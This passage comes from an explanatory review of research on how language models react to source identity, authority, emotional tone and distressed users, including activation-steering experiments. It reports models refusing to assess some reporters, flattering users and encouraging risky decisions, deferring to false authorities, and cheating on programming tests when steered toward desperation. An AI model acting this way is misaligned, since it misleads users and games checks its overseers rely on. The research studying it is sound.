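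Luna's explanations often presented the decision as an impartial refusal to use the reporter's race or age. Ignoring race should have produced the same estimate as for an undescribed person, but Luna discarded the report along with the description. Arnold and colleagues attribute this to training that discourages the use of protected characteristics, rather than to hostility toward a group. Irrelevant details such as left-handedness also made models decline more often than they did with no description, though race had the largest effect.

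The response depended partly on the word used for a group. Luna's responses mentioned identity in 65% of cases where it declined to assess someone described as "Black". In Spanish, the OpenAI models' responses never gave this reason for *negro*, the ordinary translation, but did in 70% of cases where they declined to assess an *afrodescendiente*. A rule about fairness to a group should apply equally to both words.

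Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5 never declined to assess a reporter and gave Black reporters slightly more trust than white reporters. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to assess about three-quarters of both Black and white reporters. The larger OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, declined to assess white reporters somewhat more often than Black reporters. The loss for Black reporters therefore holds only for some models and settings.

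More reasoning made the problem worse in Luna. In the main comparison of pupils and professors, the racial gap in declining rose from 21 percentage points at low effort to 39 at high effort. Soffer and colleagues found the opposite when they asked models to reason before answering. The tasks may explain the difference. On an exam question, reasoning can produce evidence that makes the other participants' identities irrelevant. In the urn game, reasoning cannot reveal whether the reporter is honest, so a longer answer gives the model more opportunity to apply whatever rule it has learned about the description.

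## Emotion: sharing, replying and giving advice

The emotional tone of a text can also change how a model responds, whoever the text comes from. Bian and colleagues studied this in their third experiment, using simulated tweets. A model could match the tone of the text, favour positive material, or judge the same facts differently because of the emotion around them. Each effect could occur without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

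### Which posts the models would share

Bian and colleagues built their 800 posts around 20 invented events, such as the first flight of a commercial flying car and strict new rules on antibiotics after a rise in resistant infections. For each event, ChatGPT wrote five neutral tweets and five for each of seven emotions: liking, happiness, surprise, sadness, fear, disgust and anger. The models then rated how willing they were to share each post, from −2 ("Not willing at all") to +2 ("Very willing").

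All three models rated the posts one at a time. ChatGPT also rated them in a combined setting, where it saw all eight versions of a tweet together and gave eight answers at once.

Every model was more willing to share posts that expressed liking, happiness or surprise than neutral ones. In the combined setting, ChatGPT was less willing to share sad, disgusted and angry posts than neutral ones. When the posts came one at a time, disgust was the only negative emotion that made a significant difference. It lowered willingness in ChatGPT and Alpaca but slightly raised it in Vicuna.

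The study's test statistics imply that the gap between positive and negative posts was about 0.9 standard deviations for ChatGPT and 0.7 for the other two models. In the combined setting, ChatGPT's gap was about 1.7 standard deviations. Bian and colleagues suggest that emotional contrasts are easier to notice when the posts appear together. The combined prompt may also have directed ChatGPT's attention to emotion, because the eight posts were about one event and differed mainly in emotion.

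The posts differed in content as well as tone, though. In one event, several universities stopped accepting an online payment service because of its high fees. The approving post praised the universities for protecting students, the sad post said their decision burdened students, and the angry post attacked the payment company. A model may be less likely to share an attack on a company for reasons unrelated to emotion. Many of the events were good news, such as a project to restore coral reefs, so angry or disgusted posts about them may also have seemed unreasonable.

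Bian and colleagues also compared ChatGPT's ratings in the combined setting with the sentiment of the posts, as scored by a program called VADER. The correlation was 0.989, and they suggested that ChatGPT may decide what to share through a process that relies on sentiment analysis. But they calculated the correlation from only eight points, one average for each version of the posts, and averaging removes most of the variation among individual posts. If all the posts in a version had the same sentiment score, and these scores explained only a fifth of the variation in willingness to share, the correlation would be about 0.45 across the 800 posts but about 0.98 across the eight averages. The reported figure therefore doesn't show that sentiment largely determined ChatGPT's rating of any particular post.

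The team attributes the preference for positive posts to internet text, which over-represents positive emotion. Training a model to be a pleasant assistant could have the same effect, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. It also had no human participants, so it cannot show whether people would have shared the same posts.

### Popular authors

In another test, Bian and colleagues showed the models identical tweets but varied the author's stated number of followers from 10 to 10 million. All three models were more willing to share tweets from authors with more followers, whatever the sentiment, though ChatGPT's willingness grew more slowly for negative tweets than for others. The researchers interpret the overall result as further evidence of authority bias and compare it to social proof, the human tendency to follow what popular or influential people do.

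Follower counts had not significantly changed the models' opinions, but the two results are compatible because sharing a post doesn't require agreeing with it. Someone might share a celebrity's remark because it is newsworthy, or even to criticise it. Although an author's popularity is weak evidence about whether esports belong in the Olympics, it is better evidence about whether other people will want to read the post.

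The two measures also differed in that the sharing question was about the post itself, while the poll questions were about the wider topic. A follower count could raise a model's rating of a post without affecting its answers on the topic. The sharing result is therefore better evidence of a preference for popular authors than of deference to their views.

### The tone of a reply

The researchers next asked the models to reply to each post as a reader. They scored the posts and the replies with VADER and LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), two programs that look up words in a dictionary. VADER's dictionary gives emotional words positive or negative scores. The program adjusts these scores for intensity and context, adds them up and converts the total, *s*, into a number between −1 and 1:

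sentiment score = *s* / √(*s*² + 15)

If the dictionary gives "sorry" −0.3, "loss" −1.3 and every other word zero, the reply "I am sorry for your loss" totals −1.6, which produces a sentiment score of −0.38. LIWC calculates the percentage of words in each of its categories. If both words are on its list of negative emotion words, it would count two of the six words, or 33%, as negative and none as positive. Both programs would rate a kind reply as negative because it mentions the misfortune it responds to.

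Across the 800 posts, the VADER scores of posts and replies had a correlation of 0.370 for ChatGPT, 0.439 for Vicuna and 0.448 for Alpaca. The sentiment of a post therefore accounted for 14% to 20% of the variation in the sentiment of the replies (the square of each correlation). Bian and colleagues called this emotional contagion.

ChatGPT's replies about the payment service suggest other explanations. Its reply to the angry post began "Sorry to hear about the frustration", which expresses sympathy rather than anger but still contains negative words. Its reply to the approving post repeated the post's two hashtags and its phrase about universities standing up for their communities. A model that copies a post's words will also tend to match its sentiment score.

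ChatGPT also agreed with authors who disagreed with each other. It told the approving author that the universities' stand was great to see and the sad author that it was disappointing. This looks more like sycophancy than contagion, since a model that agrees with everyone will sound happy when replying to happy people and unhappy when replying to sad ones. As in the Facebook experiment, counting emotional words cannot show why the tone changed.

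The replies were also more positive than the posts, especially when the posts expressed disgust or anger. LIWC found a higher percentage of positive words in the replies for every model and every version of the posts. A simple invented rule shows how a model can match the tone of a post and still be more positive:

sentiment of reply = 0.5 + 0.4 × sentiment of post

Suppose a reply's sentiment score is 0.5 plus 0.4 times the post's score. A post at −0.6 would receive a reply at 0.26, and a post at 0.8 would receive one at 0.82. The 0.4 makes happier posts receive happier replies, while the 0.5 makes the replies positive overall. The correlation that Bian and colleagues reported measures only how closely the sentiment of replies follows that of posts. A model that answered every angry post cheerfully could still produce this correlation if it answered happy posts even more cheerfully.

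*ChatGPT Reads Your Tone and Responds Accordingly* (2025), a later study of GPT-4, compared answers to the same questions asked in different tones. The model tended to "rebound" from a negative tone to a neutral or positive one instead of matching it. On sensitive subjects such as politics and medical ethics, the user's tone made almost no difference. The study suggests that safety training holds back emotional variation on these subjects. If so, the amount of matching depends on the topic as well as the model.

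### Anxiety scores after distressing stories

When a model matches the emotion in a text, its answers to a questionnaire can make this look like a change in its own condition. *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues, March 2025) reported that traumatic stories, such as an account of a car accident or a military ambush, raised GPT-4's score on a 20-item clinical anxiety questionnaire about how a person feels at the moment. The score rose from the range that indicates little or no anxiety in people to the high range. A relaxation exercise after the story lowered the score, but not to its starting level.

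*When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (Schulz and Scheuber, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Language models learn from text that describes how people feel after trauma, how they answer questionnaires and how relaxation helps them. A model can therefore produce the rise and the fall by giving the answers that such text makes likely, without any process that resembles anxiety. Schulz and Scheuber audited 43 studies that applied psychiatric terms to machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this explanation.

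One proposed test uses other models as forecasters. They predict how a person and a model would each score on the questionnaire after reading the story. If they correctly predict the rise in the model's score, researchers still can't tell whether it reflects an anxious state or a plausible continuation of the text. If they repeatedly fail to predict it, researchers have a better reason to examine the model's internal activity.

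The raised score disappears in a new conversation, as other effects of context do. Within the same conversation, the story might influence the model's other answers, but the anxiety score doesn't measure this. The University of Zurich's announcement of the study left open how such changes affect a model's performance in practice.

### Emotional users and risky decisions

Testing whether emotion changes a model's judgment requires keeping the facts of a case fixed. Shin, Han and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Effect of Emotional Context on Large Language Models' Endorsement* with users about to make a risky decision. One, a 29-year-old office worker, wanted to become a full-time writer and had about 500 followers, an income of $75 a month from essays and six months of savings. Another wanted to quit a job and borrow money to expand a three-month-old online shop, and a third wanted to emigrate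 without a concrete plan. Each user said they were sure, asked the model to agree, and then told it to say that everything would be fine.

The conversations had three versions. In the "cold" version, the user gave all the facts in one message. In the neutral version, the user spread them over several messages, without emotion. The distress version had the same facts and number of messages as the neutral version, but the user also expressed burnout, loneliness or desperation. Comparing the neutral and distress versions separates the effect of emotion from the effect of a longer conversation.

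Six commercial models each went through every version of every scenario six times, for a total of 324 conversations. A separate run of Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the six models, scored the replies for encouragement from 0 to 100 without being told the version. The average score was 12.2 in the cold version, 18.6 in the neutral version and 31.5 in the distress version. The table gives the results for each model.

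| Model | Neutral | Distress | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 25.0 | 47.6 | +22.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 48.3 | 68.1 | +19.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13.2 | 27.9 | +14.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 8.0 | 21.2 | +13.2 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 7.1 | 17.5 | +10.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.1 | 6.9 | −3.1 |

The increase was significant in all of the six models except Claude Opus 4.8. In one conversation, Opus asked whether the user wanted to reach a new life or escape the present one, and whether exhaustion was behind the wish for reassurance. The largest increase came from Google's top model, so more expensive models were not consistently safer.

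Shin and colleagues at first found the top models from Google and OpenAI resistant to emotion. But technical faults had cut off or emptied many of these models' replies, and the effect appeared when the researchers collected the replies again. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a second judge, the average increase was similar, at 13.9 points.

The endorsement score combines tone with advice. The judge gave up to four points each for encouragement, optimism, praise and supportive tone, and up to four for each of four kinds of caution, such as warnings about risk and money. The formula was:

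endorsement = (encouraging items + 16 − cautionary items) / 32 × 100

Suppose a distressed user gets the same warnings as a calm one, but the reply earns two more points for supportive tone and two more for praise. Those four points out of 32 would raise the score by 12.5 percentage points, almost the whole average effect of 12.9, without any change in the advice. Separate results for the cautionary items would show how much of the increase came from weaker warnings.

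Most of the models did not clearly endorse the decisions. In the distress version, only Gemini 2.5 Flash scored above 50, the point at which encouragement and caution balance. This midpoint is uncertain because two human coders scored the replies about 24 points higher than the judge did, though their rankings were similar to the judge's. The safest conclusion is that distress made five models more encouraging or less cautious, but did not necessarily make them approve of the decisions.

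Some change in the advice might be reasonable. The unhappy office worker said that writing was the only relief and that holding on without it seemed impossible. This shows how hard it is for the worker to stay in the job, and a good adviser could respond by suggesting a period of leave or a different job. But the worker's unhappiness does not make an income of $75 a month any safer to live on, so a weaker financial warning would be hard to defend.

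### Moral judgments and exam questions

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, measured judgment more directly by asking for a single rating. They took 4,678 situations from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, and added an emotion to each. For example, "buying a purebred puppy" instead of adopting one became "Feeling joy, I am buying a purebred puppy" in one version, while another version began with "Feeling remorse". Seven models rated how morally acceptable each version was from 1 to 7.

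Qwen-3-8B, a small open model, rated the situations 1.21 points higher with a positive emotion and 1.15 points lower with a negative one. The ratings from larger commercial models changed much less. The corresponding shifts were +0.12 and −0.24 for GPT-5.1, and −0.12 and −0.17 for Gemini 3 Flash. In two open models, Qwen-3-30B and GPT-OSS-20B, negative emotions slightly raised the average rating.

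A second set of questions came in groups of four similar claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For instance, it is reasonable to expect a boyfriend to pay for dinner because it is an anniversary, but not because one has cheated on him. Saim and Jiang added the same emotion to all four claims. If this had raised or lowered every rating equally, the reasonable claims would still have been rated higher. In Llama-3.1-8B, a negative emotion instead caused the unreasonable claims to be rated higher in 20% of the groups. The rate was only 3 or 4% in GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash, where ordinary variation between ratings could explain some of the reversals.

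An emotion can also be relevant to a moral judgment. Remorse usually raised the models' ratings, although it is a negative emotion, and relief could lower them. Saim and Jiang suggest that remorse shows the narrator recognises a wrong, while relief may imply that the narrator expected to get into trouble. If so, the models used the emotion to judge the narrator's attitude rather than absorbing a mood.

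Saim and Jiang conclude that people do not show the shifts found in models, but their evidence on people is limited. Four people rated 100 of the situations, and their average rating rose by 0.20 with positive emotions and 0.25 with negative ones. With negative emotions, one person's average fell by 0.26 and another's rose by 0.85. Each person also rated all three versions, so they could have noticed that only the emotion had changed and corrected for it, whereas the models rated each version separately.

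Emotion had much less effect on questions with a fixed answer. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) placed a short emotional sentence, such as "I am absolutely furious about this situation!", before questions from six standard tests covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and social situations. Accuracy usually changed very little.

On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the largest drop from an emotional opening sentence was 1.8 percentage points, when an angry sentence lowered GPT-OSS's accuracy from 94.7% to 92.9%. In the other three models, no emotional opening changed accuracy by more than half a point. Paraphrasing the problems lowered accuracy more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points. On medical questions, changing "I am sad" to "I am extremely sad" had little further effect, and sentences written by people gave much the same results as sentences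 written by a model.

The effects were larger and less consistent on SocialIQA, which asks about everyday social situations. The same emotion could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues also trained a small program to choose the emotion most likely to help with each question. This did better on average than using the same emotion for every question, which suggests some of the small gains and losses are predictable, even if they cancel out across a test.

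These results are consistent with those of Shin and colleagues. An angry outburst contains no information about a mathematics problem, and the model can check its answer by working through the steps. But advice about quitting a job has no single correct answer, and the distressed user keeps asking for approval. Zhao and colleagues used single questions with short prefixes, so their findings do not show that models resist emotion in longer conversations.

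### Alarm in a simulated crowd

Emotions can spread from one person to the next, but a single reply cannot show whether something similar happens between models. In *How Affect Propagates Among LLM Agents*, Durupinar (2026) tested this in a simulated crowd. A language model controlled each agent's emotions and expressions, while ordinary simulation software handled most of the movement. About every three seconds, the model received a description of an agent's personality, mood, recent memories and neighbours, then chose a new mood and outward signs such as a scream, a fearful face or a gesture.

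In one scenario, 26 agents stood in an 80-metre lane, with four panicked agents at one end. Durupinar counted an agent as panicked when its mood was both unpleasant and highly agitated. With Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, alarm travelled along the lane at about one metre per second. Over 30 runs, 97% of agents within 12 metres of the source panicked at some point, compared with 15% of those farthest away.

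Agents were panicked in 60% of their updates when they could perceive all of their neighbours' signals, and in 9% when they could perceive none. When they could perceive only voices, the rate was 48%, partly because voices reached more agents than faces or gestures did.

Some of this spread was closer to reasoning about danger than to catching a feeling. Agents that saw others shielding themselves or pointing in alarm panicked more often than agents that saw only fearful faces. The model's explanations described such gestures as signs of an external threat and a fearful face as another agent's private emotion. By this account, the agents were using their neighbours as evidence, as people do under informational influence. The prompt also included an instruction to update each agent's mood based on its surroundings, so some influence between neighbours was built into the experiment. Durupinar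 acknowledges this and presents the pattern of the spread, rather than its existence, as the finding.

Personality made a large difference to how often agents panicked. In an evacuation with an ambiguous alarm and no panicked agents at the start, 30% of updates were in the panic range when the crowd's average neuroticism was low, 83% when it was moderate and 92% when it was high. Calm agents helped only modestly. In a crowd of 24 with one panicked agent, replacing four ordinary members with calm, organised agents reduced the share of the others' updates in the panic range from 77% to 69%.

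The result also depended on the model. When Durupinar repeated the lane experiment with GPT-4o-mini, alarm did not spread in any of 20 runs, but the four agents meant to start the panic showed signs of alarm in only 3% of their updates, compared with 98% under Gemini. The other agents had almost nothing to react to, so the experiment did not test whether they would have become alarmed too. In a separate test of single responses, GPT-4o-mini gave an agent surrounded by alarmed people a strongly unpleasant and agitated mood, so the panic might have spread if the first four agents had expressed it.

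## What happens inside the model

Most of the experiments so far compared the text a model received with the text it wrote. Researchers with access to a model's parameters can also record and change the calculations in between. This can show whether deference to sources and agreement with users come from the same process, which is hard to tell from answers alone.

### Finding and removing a direction

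A language model processes text in a series of layers. After each layer, every word or part of a word has its own list of numbers, often thousands long, called activations. A list of two numbers gives the direction and length of an arrow on paper, and the same geometry applies to longer lists. To find the direction associated with a cue, researchers average the activations from many prompts with the cue and from many without it, then subtract one average from the other. Other differences between the prompts tend to cancel, leaving the change that the cue makes.

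Kumar and Chopra used their trivia questions in three versions: with no note, with the "verified source" endorsing the correct answer, and with it endorsing a wrong one. If *N*, *C* and *W* are the average activations for these versions, the authority direction is:

*v* = [(*C* − *N*) + (*W* − *N*)] / length of the sum in brackets

Dividing by the length makes *v* one unit long. Using both kinds of endorsement keeps the direction from simply representing wrong answers. But the comparison is between a note and no note, so the direction partly reflects the presence of an endorsement, whoever made it.

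The formula for removing the direction from an activation *h* is:

*h*′ = *h* − *a*(*h* · *v*)*v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how far *h* points along *v*, and *a* sets how much of that part is removed, with *a* = 1 removing all of it. Suppose a model had only two numbers per word, with averages *N* = (1, 1), *C* = (3, 6) and *W* = (5, 4). The notes shift the activations from *N* by (2, 5) and (4, 3), which add up to (6, 8). Dividing this sum by its length, 10, gives *v* = (0.6, 0.8).

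If a new prompt produces the activation (5, 5), then *h* · *v* = 5 × 0.6 + 5 × 0.8 = 7. Full removal subtracts 7 × (0.6, 0.8), or (4.2, 5.6), and leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*. The average prompt without a note had a component of 1.4, so removal does not restore the state the model would have been in without the note. Researchers therefore need to check that any effect comes from removing *v* specifically and not from disturbing the activation in general.

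### Separating sources from users

For their main test, Kumar and Chopra calculated a "source" direction from prompts in which a verified source endorsed a wrong answer, and a "user" direction from prompts in which a user claiming expertise endorsed the same answer. They then removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of wrong answers.

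| Model | Direction removed | Wrong source | Wrong user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing each direction worked best on its own cue, which suggests that deference to sources and sycophancy are partly separate. If the two directions were stronger and weaker versions of the same thing, removing the stronger one should have had the larger effect on both kinds of prompt. As a control, the researchers also removed a direction associated with the model's usual assistant persona, and none of these rates changed by more than 2.7 points.

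The separation was less complete in OLMo-3.1. Removing the user direction left deference to sources unchanged, but removing the source direction reduced agreement with users at least as much as removing the user direction did.

The two directions also point almost the same way. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was between 0.90 and 0.995 in these models. In GPT-OSS, where it was 0.995, removing the user direction from the source direction leaves only a tenth of the source direction's length. Yet removing the user direction lowered agreement with a wrong source by just 9.4 points. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part reflects the presence of an endorsement, while the small difference carries the effect specific to each cue. This is an interpretation, because they did not isolate the shared part.

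The researchers chose some layers because those layers produced the largest effects, which tends to exaggerate results. For a stricter test, they fixed the settings in advance and used 512 new questions. They calculated the difference between the source and user activations, removed what the two had in common, and added the remainder to the activations for the words of the cue, without changing the text. Shifting source prompts toward the user signal closed 55 to 61% of the gap in agreement between the two cues, and shifting user prompts toward the source signal raised agreement.

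In this test, though, the source cue referred to "a verified expert source" and the user cue only to "the user", so the cues again differed in more than the speaker's role. The experiments support testing the two kinds of deference separately, but they don't show that the model has a dedicated process for each kind of speaker.

### The authority direction without a source

Kumar and Chopra also added the authority direction to prompts that mentioned no source. Each prompt listed the correct answer and one wrong alternative, and the model replied in a sentence. At the most effective settings, OLMo-3.1 switched to the wrong answer on 58.8% of the questions it had answered correctly. GPT-OSS switched on 32.7%, OLMo-2 on 19.0% and Qwen3.5 on 16.1%. Random directions changed the results by no more than about two points.

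The direction can therefore cause errors even when the prompt contains no source to defer to, which makes those errors harder to call deference. The prompts also listed only two answers, so anything that moved the model away from the correct one would tend to move it to the wrong one.

The source direction worked on other tasks without being recalculated. On PIQA, a set of questions about everyday physical tasks, removing it lowered Qwen3.5's agreement with a wrong source from 57.3% to 4.5%, and lowered agreement in GPT-OSS and the two OLMo models by 14.6 to 22.5 points. When the researchers placed the endorsement in a system prompt or a retrieved document, removing the direction lowered agreement by about 20 to 31 points in all four models.

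Another test used conversations in which a user repeatedly asserted something false. Adding the authority direction raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS eventually gave way from 39% to 91%, and Qwen3.5's share from 45% to 63%. Because the pressure came from a user, this fits the idea that models process source and user cues in partly the same way. But adding the direction more weakly at the same layer lowered GPT-OSS's share below its usual level, to 24.5%. In one example at the stronger setting, GPT-OSS's replies became repetitive loops, so some of the conversations counted as giving way may instead reflect a breakdown in the model's ability to answer.

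The method failed in Gemma-4, even though the model often followed wrong sources. Removing the authority direction lowered its agreement only from 58.7% to 55.8%. Adding the direction flipped 10.6% of correct answers in one run but 1.7% in a repeat run. Activations along this direction rose with the strength of the cue, so the direction contained information about the endorsement but did not control the model's response to it.

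In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction lowered agreement with a wrong source by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction did (65.9). Kumar and Chopra could not separate deference to sources from the assistant persona in this model, so they left OLMo-2 out of their main conclusion.

### Expert style and professional status

Mammen and colleagues built a direction in the model's activations using answers that mentioned no source. They took about 30 questions each from science, medicine and law, and prepared correct answers in expert and novice styles. One expert-style answer called CRISPR a genome-editing technology derived from the bacterial immune system, while the novice version compared it to find-and-replace in a Word document. To get the direction, they subtracted the average activations for the novice style from those for the expert style.

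The researchers then subtracted this direction while models answered medical questions with a wrong hint attributed to a physician. The hints included the job title but were not written in an expert style. Subtracting the direction brought accuracy closer to its level without a hint, while adding it made low-status sources more persuasive. The models may have learned to associate technical writing with professional standing, so that a technical style and the word "physician" affect some of the same activations. If so, a research paper could gain influence from its style alone, as supposed in the 2023 study, although Mammen and colleagues did not test whole papers.

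Some of the novice answers also revealed the speaker's status. One began "In my class, we talked about", which identifies a student almost as clearly as a label. The model may instead have recovered accuracy by ignoring every hint, which would also help when the hints were wrong. Repeating the test with correct hints would show whether the model had become better at telling good hints from bad ones or had stopped using them.

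Two of the same researchers later found that an averaged direction could fail to reproduce a hint's effect. Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026), in *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, tested three models with 8 or 9 billion parameters on medical questions that included a wrong hint attributed to a physician. For each question, they calculated the difference between the model's activations with and without the hint. Adding this difference to the activations for the same question without the hint reproduced 63 to 82% of the switches to the hinted answer. Adding the average difference across all questions reproduced 7% or less, no better than a random direction.

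This does not rule out a general authority signal. If the physician recommended B, the difference for that question includes a shift toward B, so adding it makes the model answer B. Averaging over questions with different recommended answers cancels those shifts. Joswin and colleagues also took their measurements where the hinted answer had already overtaken the correct one, so a more general signal could have acted earlier.

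Researchers concluded that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's internal state. They had trained classifiers to identify the correct answer from the model's activations on prompts without a hint. On questions where Gemma-2-9B switched its answer after the hint, the classifiers' accuracy fell from above 90% to about 5%. Random guessing would give 25%, so the classifiers were probably detecting the hinted answer instead. But because the classifiers were trained only on prompts without hints, they could have missed the correct answer if the hint changed how the model stored it.

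One of the study's examples also counts against erasure, because Gemma still had the relevant knowledge after a wrong hint but no longer used it to choose its answer. Asked about a diabetic patient, Gemma correctly reasoned that bicarbonate in the urine would be low. With a physician's wrong hint, it wrote the same reasoning but chose an option in which bicarbonate was high.

Studies also disagree about whether expertise matters internally at all. *When Truth Is Overridden* (2025), the source of the earlier finding that stated expertise alone has little effect, concluded that models did not represent a user's claimed expertise. A model can still defer strongly to third parties while giving little weight to a user's claimed expertise, as GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 did.

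In *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each part of a prompt contributed to a model's answer. The sentence stating a fictional expert's wrong answer usually accounted for a larger share of the expert's influence when models gave way than when they resisted. The researchers concluded that models respond to the claim rather than the credentials. But that sentence also said that a "renowned authority" had explained the answer in the latest research, so it contained a credential too.

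### Representations of emotion

A note saying that a source is verified also sounds confident and positive, so Kumar and Chopra checked whether this tone explained their results. They found that the authority direction overlapped little with the directions for pleasantness and emotional intensity, and that removing those directions did not reduce agreement with wrong sources. Showing that emotion has an effect inside the model would therefore need separate evidence.

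In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for such evidence in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model wrote 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. For each emotion, the researchers averaged the activations across its stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They also removed patterns common in emotionally neutral text.

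The resulting directions responded to the meaning of a situation as well as its tone. In one test, a user reported feeling great after taking Tylenol and asked for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activation of the "terrified" direction, although the user sounded just as cheerful. A model that only copied the user's mood should not have shown this increase.

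The team also wrote eight messages for which a suitable reply would differ in mood from the user's words. Emotional activations at the end of the message correlated only weakly (0.11) with those just before the reply, partly because the team chose messages that called for a different mood. The activations just before the reply were better at predicting its emotional content, with a correlation of 0.87 compared with 0.59 for those at the end of the message. Stronger evidence came from a larger set of dialogues, in which the model used nearly unrelated directions for the emotions of the current speaker and the other speaker. The same two sets of directions applied to users, the assistant and invented characters.

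These findings make simple emotional contagion unlikely, at least in this model, because the user's emotion does not have to become the assistant's. Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for an emotional state that persisted even when it was irrelevant to the text, but found no convincing evidence of one. They caution that such a state could exist in a form their method could not detect, and that their results do not imply that the model feels anything.

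Adding the "happy", "loving" or "calm" direction to Claude's activations made it more sycophantic, while suppressing these directions made it less sycophantic but harsher. When a user believed that their paintings predicted the future, Claude normally suggested coincidence and proposed a test, but with the "loving" direction added it called the paintings a gift. All eight messages in the earlier test had raised activation along this direction before Claude replied, which may help explain why distressed users receive more encouragement. This explanation is a conjecture, because Shin and colleagues did not examine activations in their study of risky decisions.

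An emotional direction can also influence behaviour without affecting the tone of the text. On programming tasks whose tests no honest solution could pass, Claude cheated about 5% of the time when the researchers strongly suppressed the "desperate" direction and about 70% when they strongly added it. In one example of cheating with this direction added, the text showed no desperation. The word-counting programs that Bian and colleagues used would miss this kind of influence.

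In *How Emotion Shapes the Behavior of LLMs and Agents*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) steered a smaller model, Qwen3-8B, along scales of pleasantness, intensity and sense of control. On reasoning tasks, moderately positive settings improved success over neutral by an average of 3.4% for pleasantness and 4.7% for intensity, while extreme settings reduced it. A mildly unpleasant setting cut the risk of unsafe output by 52.7%. A strong sense of control also reduced that risk, but made the model give more generic refusals.

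Changing randomly chosen features had a much smaller effect. Success on a logic test varied by 3.4% along the pleasantness scale, compared with 34.1% for the features linked to emotion, so disturbance alone can't explain the results. The effects are also larger than those Zhao and colleagues found for emotional sentences on exam questions, perhaps because direct steering can change activations more than an ordinary sentence does. Steering shows how these representations can affect a model's behaviour, but not how much an emotional user normally activates them.

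### Where the tendencies come from

Bian and colleagues suspected that preference training makes models more open to outside influence, while Soffer and colleagues traced group bias to human writing. Comparing a base model, which has only learned to predict text, with later versions of the same model can help separate these two explanations.

*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) made this comparison with 13 versions of open models at different stages of training. Every base model already gave more weight to a professor's claim than to an unreliable source's. Later training changed the size of these differences and made the models firmer overall. The study also tested a plain objection from the user, with no reason or alternative answer. Base models mostly kept their answers, but every later version abandoned its answer more often than its base model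 did.

Models therefore seem to learn a ranking of sources from ordinary text, while their tendency to give in to unsupported objections comes from later training. This fits the partial separation that Kumar and Chopra found inside models. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) similarly found that base models already gave different weight to text in different conversational roles, but that the high susceptibility to false information from users came from instruction tuning.

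Later training can also strengthen a mechanism the base model already has. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) examined attention heads, the components that move information between parts of a text, in Llama-3.1-8B. The ten heads that most strongly carried a stated opinion had an average effect of 0.051 in the base model and 0.116 after instruction tuning. The heads that retrieved the answer from the model's knowledge hardly changed.

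Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar increase in how often models chose a wrong answer endorsed by two fictional experts. The base version of Llama-3.0-8B chose it 61% of the time and the instruction-tuned version 96%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 81% and 90%. Like the conformity rates that Bajaj and Tiganj reported, these figures include some mistakes the models would have made anyway.

*How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) appears to contradict this, because its base models almost never switched answers in response to misleading cues. Of the seven biases it examined, only the tendency to follow a suggested answer left a clear trace in base models' activations. The difference may come from how bias is measured. Suppose a professor's claim lowers a base model's confidence in the correct answer from 80% to 60%, while an unreliable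 source lowers it to 75%. The model distinguishes between the sources, but its flip rate is zero because its answer stays the same. If later training amplifies both effects, the professor's claim may start to flip answers, and the bias will look new even though the base model already had it.

More training does not always increase deference. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) measured susceptibility to authority cues at 17.4% in GPT-5.4 and 49.2% in Llama 3.1, and suggested that the more extensive later training of leading commercial models reduces the bias. The two models also differ in size and training data, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of later training, but it is consistent with the finding that later training can make models firmer. Bian and colleagues' proposed explanation fits how models give in to users better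 than how they rank sources, since that ranking was already present in base models.

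## How far the resemblance to people goes

The claim that language models mirror human social cognition can mean that they shift in the same direction as people, by similar amounts, or for the same reasons. Bian and colleagues found shifts in models and matched them to shifts that psychologists had reported in people. They tested no human participants, so their results bear mainly on direction. Researchers would need to give people and models the same task to compare the sizes of the shifts, and use tasks on which different reasons lead to different answers to compare the reasons.

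### Judging competence, benevolence and integrity

In *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, Lerman and Dover (2025) put the same questions to five models from OpenAI and Google and to about 1,000 people. The questions were about a senior manager, a friend seeking a business loan, a friend setting up a charity, a trip instructor and a babysitter. Each description gave the person's age, gender and religion, and described them as high or low in competence, benevolence (concern for others) and integrity. Varying these details produced 144 versions of each scenario. Every model answered each version 12 times, for 43,200 runs in all. For each scenario, 200 people each judged one version.

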